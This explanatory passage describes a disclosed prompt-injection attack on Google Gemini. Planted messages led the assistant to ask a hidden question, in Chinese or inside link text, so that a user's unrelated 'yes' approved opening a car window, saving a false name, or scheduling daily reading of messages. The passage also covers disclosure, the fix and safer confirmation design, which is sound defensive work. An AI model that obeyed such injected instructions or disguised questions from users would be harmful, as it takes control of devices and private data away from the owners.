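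Google had already protected Gemini against a simpler version of this attack. Yair's messages could not make it open a window when the user next said "yes" or "thanks". But if Gemini first asked whether the user wanted to open the window, a "yes" did open it. Yair inferred that Google's software compared the user's answer with Gemini's last question. The attacker therefore needed Gemini to ask a question that the victim would not understand or hear. Yair found two ways:

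- Gemini asked about the window in Chinese, then asked in English whether that was all the user needed. An English speaker would take the Chinese for a glitch and answer the second question.
- Gemini put the question about the window in the text of a link, which it displayed but did not read aloud. What the user heard was an apology for an error and the question "are you there?"

In both cases the victim said "yes" to a harmless question, and the software treated the answer as permission to open the window. Yair combined the two methods by hiding the Chinese text in a link, so a driver who wasn't looking at the screen would hear nothing unusual.

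A perfect voice check would have accepted that "yes", because the owner said it. The confirmation failed because the software treated the owner's answer to one question as the answer to another. Asking the user to say "open the window" would be safer, since the user would have to name the action. Approval on a screen would also work if separate software wrote the description of the action, so that instructions in a message couldn't change or hide it.

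SafeBreach reported the problem to Google in August 2025, and in November Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had fixed it. The researchers found no evidence of real-world attacks using the method, according to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*. Google made the fix on its own servers, so users did not have to update an app. Users can stop Gemini from reading notifications by disconnecting the Utilities app in its settings, according to The Hacker News (2026).

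Stricter voice checks are more practical if they apply only to risky requests. Suppose a household makes 20 requests a day, and one of them is to unlock a door. If the check wrongly rejects 5 percent of the requests it covers, checking every request would cause one wrongful refusal a day, while checking only the door request would cause one every 20 days. A stricter threshold that wrongly rejected 10 percent of door requests would cause one every 10 days, and the owner could then use a phone or a key. Guests could still control the lights, since those requests wouldn't be checked.

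Deciding which requests are risky is difficult because even turning on a plug or asking a question can do harm. An instruction to remember something may also affect later conversations. Yair used the same kind of misdirected "yes" to make Gemini save a false name for the user and schedule a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 p.m. Once created, such a task runs without a spoken request, so there is no voice to check. The assistant therefore has to ask for approval when someone creates the task, and explain what the task will do each day.
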